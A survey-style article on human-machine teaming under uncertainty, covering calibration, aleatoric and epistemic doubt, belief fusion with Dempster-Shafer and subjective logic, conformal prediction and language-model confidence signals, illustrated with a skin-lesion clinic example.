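# Human-machine teaming under uncertainty: measuring, combining and communicating doubt among people, models and data sources

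## What a human-machine team is and what it can be unsure about

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system that contribute to the same task and depend on each other's output. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans with image-analysis software, and social network moderators working with a classifier that sends them the posts it cannot label with confidence. Databases, sensors and patient records often supply some of the evidence. Any team member or data source can be wrong, so whoever acts on its output has to judge how far to rely on it. Researchers who study teaming under uncertainty look for ways to measure that doubt, communicate it and use it in decisions. Most of this work aims for complementarity, meaning that the team does better than its best member would alone.

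Definitions of a human-machine team differ in how much they require beyond mutual dependence. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, distinguish teaming, a partnership with a shared objective, from human-machine interaction, any exchange through an interface. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, quote a fuller definition that also requires complementary abilities, shared mental models and trust. They doubt that a researcher could use it to tell a teammate from a tool.

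In a hypothetical case, a patient comes to a clinic with a dark spot on one shoulder. An image model estimates from a photograph that the lesion has a 30% chance of being malignant. A doctor examines the patient, feels the lesion and asks whether it has changed. The patient's record lists an earlier melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The model received only the photograph, so what the doctor learns by touch and conversation is hidden information, meaning facts that the person can use but the model cannot observe. Combining all of this into a single probability requires a calculation with its own assumptions.

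### Advising, combining and delegating

Most human-machine teams follow one of three workflows, which *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls assistance, combination and delegation. Assistance, in which the model advises and the person decides, is by far the most common. For example, the doctor sees the 30%, weighs it against the examination and gives the answer.

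In combination, the person and the model each give an answer, and a rule or another model merges the two. Astronomers have identified supernovae by combining volunteers' classifications with those of a neural network. In delegation, a routing rule sends each case to either the person or the model, who answers it alone. On online platforms, for example, software removes plainly prohibited content, and people review the ambiguous posts, where cultural context and common sense matter more.

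The workflow affects what the team needs to know about its own doubt. A doctor who receives advice from a model needs to know how far to trust its estimate of 30%. Merging the two judgments requires putting the doctor's doubt and the model's on a common scale, even if the doctor said only "suspicious". A routing rule has to estimate whether the doctor or the model is more likely to be right about a particular lesion before either has assessed it, which is difficult when the doctor's advantage comes from facts that the routing software cannot observe.

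### Tool or teammate

The subject has roots in human factors, uncertainty quantification and multi-agent research. Human factors, the study of people working with machines, contributed the account of teams and control. Field studies of military teams go back to the 1950s, and by 1976 Sheridan and Johannsen were describing the supervisor who monitors an automatic system and intervenes when something goes wrong. Uncertainty quantification, the numerical measurement of doubt, contributed much of the vocabulary. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces its main terms from debates about the meaning of probability, through the modelling of risk, into machine learning in the 2010s. Multi-agent research, the study of how several programs or robots coordinate, contributed the requirement that others be able to observe, predict and direct an artificial team member. The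 three fields had met by 2018, when Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues called in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) for decision aids that tell the human decision maker how uncertain they are and why. Their example was route planning for peacekeepers in a city with little historical data. Language models then widened the field to agents, programs that plan and call other software over many steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues collected 120 core papers in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), and among these, work on agents is nearly absent before 2024 and grows quickly afterwards.

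*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces sixty years of debate over whether a machine can be a teammate, from J. C. R. Licklider's picture of the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart's 1962 programme of augmenting human abilities to the present objections of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Shneiderman would drop the word "teammate" because he thinks it blurs who is responsible and leads users to expect abilities that designers cannot deliver. He prefers "supertool" because, in his view, it makes clear that a person is in control.

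In *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a National Academies committee concerned with military AI replied that a team requires interdependence but does not require every member to be human. Soldiers, for example, have long worked with animals. A helmet or a map also improves a soldier's performance, but it is not a team member because it has no interdependent capabilities of its own. The committee added that calling a system a team member does not give it equal authority or responsibility, and conceded that the AI systems of the time fell substantially short of what a good teammate must do.

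Hughes and Habli sorted 54 experimental studies, from 53 papers on human-AI teaming, by how the team members depended on one another, divided roles, led and communicated. In the largest cluster, 18 studies, one AI system made recommendations and one person decided, usually on a task the person could have done alone. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say what makes the AI in that cluster more than a tool. If a team must include a perceived teammate with unique abilities, 25 of the 54 studies don't qualify as studies of teams. They also warn that a finding about shared leadership from a video game in which person and machine play the same role is unlikely to apply when a person accepts or rejects an AI's recommendations.

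For questions of doubt, what the software is called matters less than whether people depend on it. A doctor who acts on the 30% figure is exposed to its errors either way. The broad definition therefore includes advisory software, but it does not address Shneiderman's worry about responsibility, and it makes the warning about transferring results more pressing.

### Doubt that more information could remove

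The 30% could reflect different kinds of doubt. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the usual distinction with two examples. Uncertainty about how a tossed coin will land is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness and further information cannot reduce it. Someone asked whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" may be just as unsure, but this uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from missing knowledge, so more information can reduce it, and here a dictionary would settle the question.

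The difference between these kinds of doubt may not matter when somebody has to answer at once, but it does when they can wait, ask or hand the case over. According to Lin and colleagues, an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while not knowing a fact calls for looking it up or passing the case on.

The standard formula uses entropy, written H, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. Let θ stand for the models that remain plausible after training, x for the input and y for the outcome. Then

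H(average prediction) = average of H(each model's prediction) + I(y; θ | x)

The average on the right is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information I is the epistemic part, which measures how much the plausible models disagree. Suppose two equally plausible models both put the lesion at 30%. The total is 0.88 bits, all of it aleatoric. If one model instead gives 5% and the other 55%, their average is still 30%, so the doctor would see the same number on the screen. The total is also still 0.88 bits, but only 0.64 bits are aleatoric, and the remaining 0.24 come from disagreement between the models.

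Uncertainty in real systems seldom splits so cleanly. A deployed language model is a single set of weights, with no alternative models to compare it with. As Lin and colleagues point out, treating it as the only plausible model sets the epistemic part to zero and counts ignorance as randomness. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite experiments in which estimates of the two parts, across a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two estimates were nearly interchangeable. They also show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. If a learner has narrowed the chance of an event to either exactly 0 or exactly 1, its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement between models, but close to its minimum when defined by how many models remain plausible.

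The line between aleatoric and epistemic doubt blurs further once a system can ask questions. If a chatbot in the clinic has only the photograph, its remaining doubt is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But if it can ask whether the spot has grown since the spring, the reply might change the estimate a lot, which makes the same doubt reducible and therefore epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues resolve this by following the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded in 2009 that the modeller chooses the label, and that it only indicates which doubts the modeller intends to reduce.

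Kirchhof and colleagues want a separate category, underspecification uncertainty, for cases in which the user has left out information or not made the task clear. An earlier analysis found ambiguities of this sort in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of Google queries. A system could ask the user to clarify, but only if it detects the gap. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents tend to be systematically overconfident, which weakens the signals meant to trigger a question.

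Asking is one way to get a different kind of evidence, and the kind can matter more than the amount. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a construction in which every training example comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while the case to predict lies in another region, where a single hidden bit determines the label. More examples from the training region never reduce the doubt about that case, but one example from the other region removes it. Young therefore splits uncertainty into three parts: an aleatoric part, a part that more data of the same kind would reduce, and a part that only data from a different source would reduce. The construction is an extreme case. If a small fraction of the training examples came from the missing region, more data would eventually help, but the number of examples needed grows as that fraction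 shrinks. A skin model trained on almost no examples of a rare type of lesion is in about this position.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" still have defenders, including Kirchhof and colleagues, who grant that the terms convey a rough intention quickly and remain useful in training, when researchers choose which data to collect next. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) would instead replace them with an analysis that starts from the decision at hand and the consequences of getting it wrong. That seems more useful for a working team. A note in the patient's file that a sharper photograph or a biopsy could change the 30% helps the doctor decide what to do next more than a note that the 30% is "partly epistemic".

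### Calibration and discrimination

Whatever its source, a stated probability can be checked against what happens. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies within a chosen group of cases. Let Φ be a rule that sorts cases into groups, and let f_y(x) be the probability that a predictor gives to answer y in case x. Nalisnick and colleagues call the predictor calibrated for that grouping when, for every case and every answer,

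f_y(x) = Pr(y | Φ(x))

The stated probability equals the frequency of that answer in the group to which the case belongs. The most familiar version of this condition groups cases by stated confidence. If c is the confidence and Y = 1 means that a claim proves right, it requires Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the predictor uses. For example, three in ten of the lesions to which the model assigns a 30% probability of malignancy should turn out to be malignant.

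Perfect calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lesions are malignant. A forecaster who gives every lesion a 10% chance of being malignant, without looking at the photographs, is perfectly calibrated. But the forecast is useless for deciding whom to send for a biopsy, because it is the same for every patient.

What the base-rate forecaster lacks is discrimination, the ability of a confidence signal to rank right answers above wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Lin and colleagues give its meaning as a probability:

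AUROC = Pr(c_i > c_j | Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0)

Here the claim being tested is "this lesion is malignant". AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion has a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect ranking. The table compares three forecasters on the 1,000 lesions.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of malignancy | Calibrated? | AUROC |
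|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% for all 1,000 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Two levels | 30% for 200 lesions (60 malignant), 5% for 800 (40 malignant) | Yes | 0.72 |
| Two levels, halved | 15% for the same 200, 2.5% for the same 800 | No | 0.72 |

Halving every predicted probability doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC stays at 0.72 even though the probabilities become badly misleading. The ranking would still be enough for a clinic that only wants to know whom to examine first, but a clinic that sends everyone above 20% for a biopsy would no longer send anyone.

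Whether a model is calibrated depends as much on which cases are grouped together as on the formula. Suppose that 50 of the 200 lesions the model put at 30% came from phone photographs, and only 5 of those were malignant. The other 150 came from the clinic's camera, and 55 were malignant. The model is calibrated across all 200, but the true rate is 10% for phone photographs and about 37% for the clinic's camera. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a scale that runs from a single group containing every case, where predicting the base rate is enough to be calibrated, to groups so fine that only the best possible predictor passes. The 30% in the clinic falls between these extremes. It may be right for lesions that look like this one but wrong for the subset in patients who have already had a melanoma.

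### Doubt that arises in the exchange

Communication between a well-calibrated model and a careful doctor can still go wrong. In *Characterizing Interaction Uncertainty in Human-Machine Teams*, Wenskovitch, Fallon and colleagues (2024) proposed the term interaction uncertainty for doubt that arises in two-way communication between people and machines. They drew on research in cognitive psychology, multi-agent systems, teaming and data analysis. They mapped causes and effects of this uncertainty and outlined ways to reduce it in a high-consequence scenario.

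In the clinic, the doctor might type "previous melanoma" into the system and see that the screen still shows 30%. The history may have made no difference to the estimate, or the model may never have received the note. Similarly, if the doctor clicks "reject", the software has no record of whether the doctor thought the estimate was too high, thought it was too low or had already booked a biopsy. Listing the inputs behind the estimate on the screen would help with the first problem, and adding a box for the doctor's reason would help with the second, but more photographs would help with neither.

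Such misunderstandings are harder to rule out when the machine can change between exchanges. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, distinguish doubt about what an agent will do over a series of steps, doubt about whether its outputs rest on evidence, and doubt about whether the same goals, limits and abilities still govern it. They argue, on theoretical grounds, that when a person and an agent repeatedly update in response to each other, they can worsen a misunderstanding as well as correct it. A software update, a new instruction from the developer or a stored memory of earlier conversations can each change how an agent behaves, sometimes without the user's knowledge. A doctor may spend several months learning how to interpret this model's 30%, and an overnight update may then change what that figure means.

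## Choosing a form in which to state uncertainty

Suppose a doctor sees a 50% chance that a lesion is malignant from each of two image models. The first model was trained on a thousand lesions much like this one, 500 of which were malignant. The second was trained on nothing comparable and returns 50% only because it has no evidence for either answer.

The difference does not matter for a decision made on the spot. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of malignancy exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and both estimates are 50%. The difference matters once new evidence arrives. Suppose the next ten lesions of this type are all malignant. A simple counting rule that starts with one imaginary malignant case and one imaginary benign case then raises the first estimate to 50.5% and the second to 92%.

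A displayed probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is little evidence, and the number alone does not show which. The main alternatives are a range of probabilities, belief masses, a list of possible answers and a written reason for the doubt. Most of these are harder to calculate with than a single probability.

### Single probabilities and ranges

A single probability is the easiest form to calculate with. Software can multiply it along a chain of events, update it when a test result comes in and weigh it against costs, as in the biopsy example. Some systems keep only a measure of how unsure the model is, such as entropy. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) points out that this may be enough, without a diagnosis, for a program that only has to decide whether to call a doctor. Both 50% estimates have an entropy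 of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, so entropy does not distinguish them either.

A range shows how much evidence supports a probability. If 500 of 1,000 lesions were malignant, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 53%. If there are no cases to draw on, the only defensible range is 0% to 100%. A team can also produce a range by collecting every probability distribution it considers reasonable and reporting the lowest and highest probabilities among them. The set might contain the answers of several models, or one model's answers under different assumptions about how common melanoma is among the clinic's patients.

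Ranges are harder to combine. Take two events that each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that both happen is 25%. If nobody knows how they are related, it could be anything from 0%, if they never occur together, to 50%, if they always do. A few steps like this can make a range too wide to use. A wide range also leaves the decision open. The range from 47% to 53% is entirely above the clinic's 20% cutoff, but 0% to 100% includes values on both sides of it. The clinic then needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case, which would send every patient with an unfamiliar lesion for a biopsy.

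Starting from complete ignorance also makes it hard to learn from evidence. If the set includes every possible starting opinion, however strongly held, no amount of evidence will narrow the range, because some opinions will always stay near 0% and others near 100%. To learn, the team has to limit how much weight a starting opinion can carry.

### Belief masses and subjective logic

Dempster-Shafer theory, named after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, lets a source leave part of its judgement uncommitted. The source distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of answers as well as single answers. A dermatologist who is sure that a lesion is cancerous, but not which cancer it is, can put mass on "melanoma or carcinoma" without dividing it between the two. Two quantities follow from the masses m:

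Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over every set B contained in A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A

The belief in A, Bel(A), is the total mass of the evidence that implies A, and its plausibility, Pl(A), is the total mass of the evidence compatible with A. A source with no information about the lesion assigns all its mass to "malignant or benign". The belief in malignancy is then 0 and its plausibility is 1, which matches the range from 0% to 100%.

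Subjective logic is a version of this idea that converts easily to an ordinary probability. Jøsang (2007), in *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs*, defines an opinion about a yes-or-no question as four numbers: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and base rate a. The first three add up to 1. The base rate is the probability that the source would use if it had no evidence about the case. The conversion is

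P = b + a·u

so the base rate decides how to divide the uncommitted part. Kaplan and colleagues show how to get an opinion from counts. With r malignant cases and s benign ones, b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2) and u = 2/(r + s + 2). The two 50% estimates then look quite different.

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Base rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 malignant, 500 benign | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 50% |
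| No cases | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The second probability is just the base rate. In a clinic where one lesion in ten is malignant, a base rate of 0.1 would be more sensible than 0.5. It would leave the first probability at 49.9% and lower the second to 10%.

The uncertainty u differs from the estimate's margin of error. Kaplan and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as P(1 − P)/(r + s + 3), so the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points after a thousand cases and 29 points after none. The value of u also depends on the prior weight, a setting that limits how much a starting opinion counts and is 2 in the formulas. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), which applies subjective logic to engineers' arguments for a system's safety, notes that a higher weight requires more evidence before uncertainty falls. After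 ten cases, u is 0.17 with a weight of 2 but 0.5 with a weight of 10. Two programs with different weights could therefore report very different uncertainty from the same records.

Neural networks do not keep a tally of similar cases, so designers have to train them to produce opinions. Kaplan and colleagues describe evidential deep learning, which replaces the network's usual final layer with non-negative outputs and treats these as counts of evidence for each answer. The network is meant to give even beliefs and low uncertainty for a case near many examples of both classes, and high uncertainty for a case far from all its training data. They report that the method estimated uncertainty significantly better than leading Bayesian neural networks on standard benchmarks. The counts are still the network's estimates, so they need checking like any other confidence signal.

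### Merging opinions

The main attraction of subjective logic for a team is that it can merge sources with different amounts of evidence, but the right formula depends on whether the evidence overlaps. Suppose two dermatologists each report on ten similar lesions, eight of them malignant. Each opinion has a belief of 0.67 and an uncertainty of 0.17, which converts to 75%. If the dermatologists saw different patients, Jøsang's cumulative fusion adds up their evidence:

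b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

u = u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

The merged belief is 0.73 and the uncertainty falls to 0.09, exactly as if one person had seen twenty lesions, sixteen of them malignant. The probability rises to 77%. If both dermatologists reviewed the same ten patients, the second report adds no evidence, and averaging fusion is the better choice:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂)

u = 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂)

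This leaves the opinion unchanged. Using the cumulative formula here would count the same ten patients twice.

Jøsang (2018) stresses in *Categories of Belief Fusion* that no single rule for combining opinions suits every situation. He recommends cumulative fusion for independent sensors, such as a fingerprint reader and a voice recogniser, and averaging for a jury whose members have all heard the same trial. For doctors choosing among diagnoses, he suggests a weighted rule under which a doctor with no evidence has no effect on the result. Averaging the two 50% models would produce an opinion backed by 500 cases, half the evidence behind the first model. The weighted rule would keep the first model's thousand-case opinion unchanged, because the second model has no evidence.

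The number of parameters in a full opinion also grows quickly with the number of possible answers. According to Jøsang, an opinion over k answers that can assign belief mass to any group of them has 2^k + k − 3 free parameters. For ten diagnoses that is 1,031, compared with nine for an ordinary probability distribution. Restricting belief mass to single diagnoses reduces the total to 19, but then the dermatologist can no longer assign any to "melanoma or carcinoma".

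### Zadeh's two doctors

Dempster-Shafer theory has a combination rule of its own, and it has been controversial since the 1980s. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses from two sources and assigns each product to the answers on which the sources agree:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B)·m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A]/(1 − K)

K is the conflict, the sum of the products for which B and C have nothing in common. The rule discards these products and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K so that they again add up to 1.

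Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, objected to dividing by 1 − K, where K is the conflict between the sources. In his example, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) works through the arithmetic. The doctors agree only on the tumour, with a product of 0.0001, so K is 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

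Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it a mass of exactly 0, and the second ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both doctors are completely reliable, only the tumour is left. Multiplying their probabilities by Bayes' rule, from equal starting odds, gives the same result. If each doctor instead gives 0.001 to the disease the other favours, taking it from the 0.99, the combined probability of a tumour drops to about 5%.

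*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) traces the odd result to the assumption that the doctors are completely reliable, which real doctors are not, and describes two remedies. An analyst can discount each source before combining them. If 10% of each doctor's mass moves to "any of the three", Dempster's rule gives 47% to meningitis, 47% to concussion and 1% to a tumour, with 5% uncommitted. Alternatively, the analyst can skip the division and keep the 0.9999 as a measure of how badly the sources contradict each other.

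Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the fault lay in Zadeh's model of the problem. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistical software package, develops that reply. It assumes that each doctor considered only two diseases and that at least one diagnosis is correct. The combined mass on "meningitis or concussion" is then 0.98, and the plausibility of a tumour is 0.02. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, counters that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original problem open.

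Zadeh also raised a stricter objection. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) allows two sources to be combined only if a single table of individuals could have produced both reports without contradiction. A source that gives two exclusive answers 2/3 and 1/3 could not be combined with one that gives them 1/3 and 2/3, so this condition would exclude a lot of ordinary disagreement. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013) replied with a different model of what the masses mean, in which the restriction does not affect the rule. Both papers date from the 1980s and went online much later.

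In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016), Shafer recalls that he had always restricted the rule to "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", and that critics complained he offered only intuition for recognising them. He answered that Bayesian updating depends on the same kind of intuitive judgement about independence.

The remedies change either the example or the rule, which is sensible for a clinic that wants to merge opinions. A conflict of 0.9999 means that the two reports cannot both be right, and the software should alert a person to this before it divides by 0.0001. The patient may have a fourth disease that neither doctor considered. *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* (2023) argues that an extended form of evidence theory can express this fear of something nobody has thought of, whereas probability is limited to the possibilities already listed.

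### A list with a known error rate

A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. A clinic that accepts a 10% error rate, for example, would choose 90%. Split conformal prediction, the basic method for producing these sets, works with almost any model that scores each answer. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses a common score for classification, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high score means that the model rated the true label as unlikely.

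1. Train the model, then leave it unchanged.
2. Take 99 further cases with known diagnoses, called the calibration cases, and compute the score for each.
3. Sort the scores and find the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, counting from the smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every label whose score would be 0.85 or less. These are the labels to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

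If the model assigns a new lesion a 55% probability of being an ordinary mole, 30% of being melanoma, 10% of being a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth) and 5% of being anything else, the list is "mole, melanoma".

The guarantee rests on a simple ranking argument. Suppose the 99 calibration cases and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the true label is on the list. Ties between scores can only raise this figure. In general, for n calibration cases and an error target α,

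Pr(true label is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

The argument does not require the model to be accurate or calibrated. A poor model simply tends to produce longer lists.

The 90% is an average over patients and over possible sets of calibration cases. With any one set of 99 cases, the long-run rate will usually differ from 90% by a few percentage points. The rate can also differ greatly between groups of patients. Suppose 80% of patients have photographs from the clinic's camera, and their lists are right 97.5% of the time. If the lists for the remaining patients, who sent phone photographs, are right only 60% of the time, the overall rate is still 90%.

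In an extreme case, a base-rate forecaster gives every lesion a 10% probability of being malignant. Every benign lesion then scores 0.10 and every malignant one 0.90. If at least 90 of the 99 calibration lesions are benign, the 90th smallest score is 0.10, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.90 to be listed. Every patient's list therefore contains only "benign". If one lesion in ten is malignant, the lists include the correct label for 90% of patients, but for none of those with cancer.

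The clinic can avoid this by setting separate cutoffs for malignant and benign lesions, so that each group has its own 90% guarantee. Noorani and colleagues split their calibration cases in a similar way for lists that a person and a model build together. Each group needs at least nine calibration cases for a 10% error target. A guarantee for one patient would need stronger assumptions, because no group of past cases shares everything about that patient.

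Exchangeability is often the weakest assumption. Noorani and colleagues call it fragile, partly because people change their behaviour as they learn what the AI is good at. In the clinic, the cutoff of 0.15 could become invalid, without any warning on the screen, if the camera is replaced or doctors begin referring different kinds of patients.

Lists are also awkward to merge. If two models each produce lists with 90% coverage, keeping only the labels on both lists guarantees only 80% coverage, because each model's list can omit the correct label for a different 10% of patients. And a list does not solve the original problem, because with a cutoff of 0.15, both of the 50% estimates produce the same list, "malignant, benign".

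### Reasons, and doubt that is not about facts

Stating the reason for each estimate, such as "500 of 1,000 similar lesions were malignant" or "no similar lesions in the training data", can distinguish the two without new mathematics. The second reason also suggests getting evidence elsewhere. Bhatt and colleagues describe a method called CLUE that identifies which inputs are responsible for a model's uncertainty, so some of these reasons could come from the model itself.

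Reasons are especially useful for data sources, which can be unreliable in many ways. *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020) lists a camera's location, its image quality, any delay in the feed and how far the team trusts the partner who supplies it. In the paper's example, software trained on general video clips watches a nightclub and keeps reporting shot put and hammer throwing. A user can mark both as normal for that camera, so that later programs ignore them. Lowering the confidence score would not have explained what was wrong. But software cannot multiply written reasons as it can probabilities, and people may describe the same problem in different words.

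Some researchers think that words are necessary because numbers do not suit every kind of uncertainty. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, accept that a number suits a gap in knowledge, such as whether an infection is bacterial. They contrast such gaps with hermeneutic uncertainty, which arises when people can legitimately interpret the same situation in more than one way. They consider ethical uncertainty, about what the right response would be, an important part of hermeneutic uncertainty.

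The main example Delacroix and colleagues give is a patient who visits often with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. Software could give a probability for each medical condition, but the doctor also has to decide whether to ask directly, when disclosure might put the patient at risk, and what to write in the record. The answers depend on values and professional norms that are still changing, so more data would not settle them. Delacroix and colleagues fear that constant attention to percentages will weaken doctors' ability to notice such situations. They want the system to suggest that family circumstances deserve attention and that the patient may need more time to talk. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would decide together when it should do so and in what words.

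The argument for numbers is that the doctor still has to act. Whitaker, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *Workshop on Quantification, Communication, and Interpretation of Uncertainty* that rational decisions require a known level of uncertainty. They cite the C-17 transport plane, which failed load tests in 1993 after overly optimistic computer modelling and cost tens of millions of dollars to redesign. Although that example comes from engineering, the abuse case also involves factual questions. A doctor prompted to consider family circumstances still doesn't know whether this pattern of visits points to abuse in one patient in two or one in two hundred, and the difference should affect what happens next.

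The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have extended the mathematics of uncertainty to ethics, developing formal ways to weigh competing moral views. Delacroix and colleagues accept that these methods give an individual a principled way to decide, but worry that they cut short the conversations through which a profession works out its standards.

Disagreement about interpretation can be measured. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) turns data labellers' judgements into opinions, discounts each according to the labeller's reliability and merges them. If 100 experienced doctors would ask the patient directly and 100 would not, and all count as fully reliable, the result is a belief of 0.495, a disbelief of 0.495 and an uncertainty of 0.01. This accurately records how the doctors are divided, but it looks the same as an estimate of 50% based on 200 cases. It does not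 mean there is a 50% chance that asking is the right thing to do.

The objection therefore seems right about what such a number would mean, but it does not justify withholding numbers about the facts. The claim that percentages erode professional judgement needs separate evidence, and Delacroix and colleagues support it with examples and argument, not an experiment. A reasonable compromise for the clinic would be to give a probability for the diagnosis, state the evidence for it, and use words for the question of how to treat the patient.

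The table shows how each form would present the two 50% estimates. Its suggested uses are based on the information each form can convey, since people may misread any form.

| Form | 500 malignant in 1,000 | Nothing known | Good for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 50% | 50% | Immediate decisions with known costs; long calculations | Hides the amount of evidence |
| Range or set of distributions | 47% to 53% | 0% to 100% | Checking whether a decision would survive the doubt | Can widen at each step; may leave the decision open |
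| Dempster-Shafer masses | Nearly all on the two single answers | All on "malignant or benign" | Evidence that points to a group of answers | Many numbers to specify; rescaling can hide conflict |
| Subjective-logic opinion | b = 0.499, d = 0.499, u = 0.002 | b = 0, d = 0, u = 1 | Updating, and merging sources with unequal evidence | Needs a base rate, a prior weight and knowledge of any overlap |
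| Prediction set | Malignant, benign | Malignant, benign | Shortlists with a chosen average error rate | No guarantee for the individual patient |
| Written reason | "500 of 1,000 similar lesions were malignant" | "No similar lesions in the training data" | Deciding what to find out next; questions of interpretation or ethics | Software cannot calculate with it directly |

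## Finding out how far a model's confidence can be trusted

An image classifier returns a probability for each label, but a language model returns text, so users have to obtain a confidence figure separately. The four common ways to do this can give very different figures for the same answer. Checking any of these methods requires past questions with known answers.

### Where the figure comes from

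A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, that letter's probability can serve as the model's confidence. For a longer answer, software can multiply the probabilities of all its tokens. Neither method requires extra computation from the model, but *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that most frontier models do not consistently provide these probabilities.

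Anyone can ask a model the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. Suppose a language model reads the notes on the patient's shoulder lesion ten times and answers "melanoma" four times, "malignant melanoma" three times, "mole" twice and "seborrhoeic keratosis" once. If we count these as four different answers, their entropy is 1.85 bits and the most common answer has a 40% share. But "melanoma" and "malignant melanoma" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy is the entropy after grouping answers by meaning. In this example it is 1.16 bits, and the largest group contains 70% of the answers.

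Earlier experiments had found that grouping answers by meaning gives better confidence scores. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason. Accepting a wrong answer has the same consequences however the model worded it, so the decision to accept or reject should depend on the probability of the whole group. The method's main drawback is that the model must generate every answer several times. It also misses consistent mistakes, since a model that gives the same wrong diagnosis ten times has a semantic entropy of zero.

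Verbal confidence is the confidence a model reports when asked, which might be a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase such as "highly likely". How people understand such phrases is a separate problem. Getting a model's verbal confidence takes only a short extra request and no special access. Oh and colleagues note that verbal confidence lacks a theoretical basis, because nothing in how a model produces it ties it to the chance of being right.

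A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is correct, using the model's internal activations (the numbers passed between its layers). Training one requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong and access to the activations, so a clinic could not build one for a model it can reach only through a chat window.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Main weakness |
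|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Output probabilities | Almost none | Less informative after long answers or long reasoning |
| Repeated answers | Ordinary use | Several more answers | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| Verbal confidence | Ordinary use | One short request | No theoretical link to correctness |
| Probe | Internal activations and marked answers | Little, after training | Unavailable for closed models |

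Estienne and colleagues tested one hybrid method, Is True, which shows the model its own answer, prompts it to judge whether that answer is correct and measures the probability of the token "True".

### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of how far confidence departs from accuracy is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An analyst sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

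ECE = sum over bins of (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

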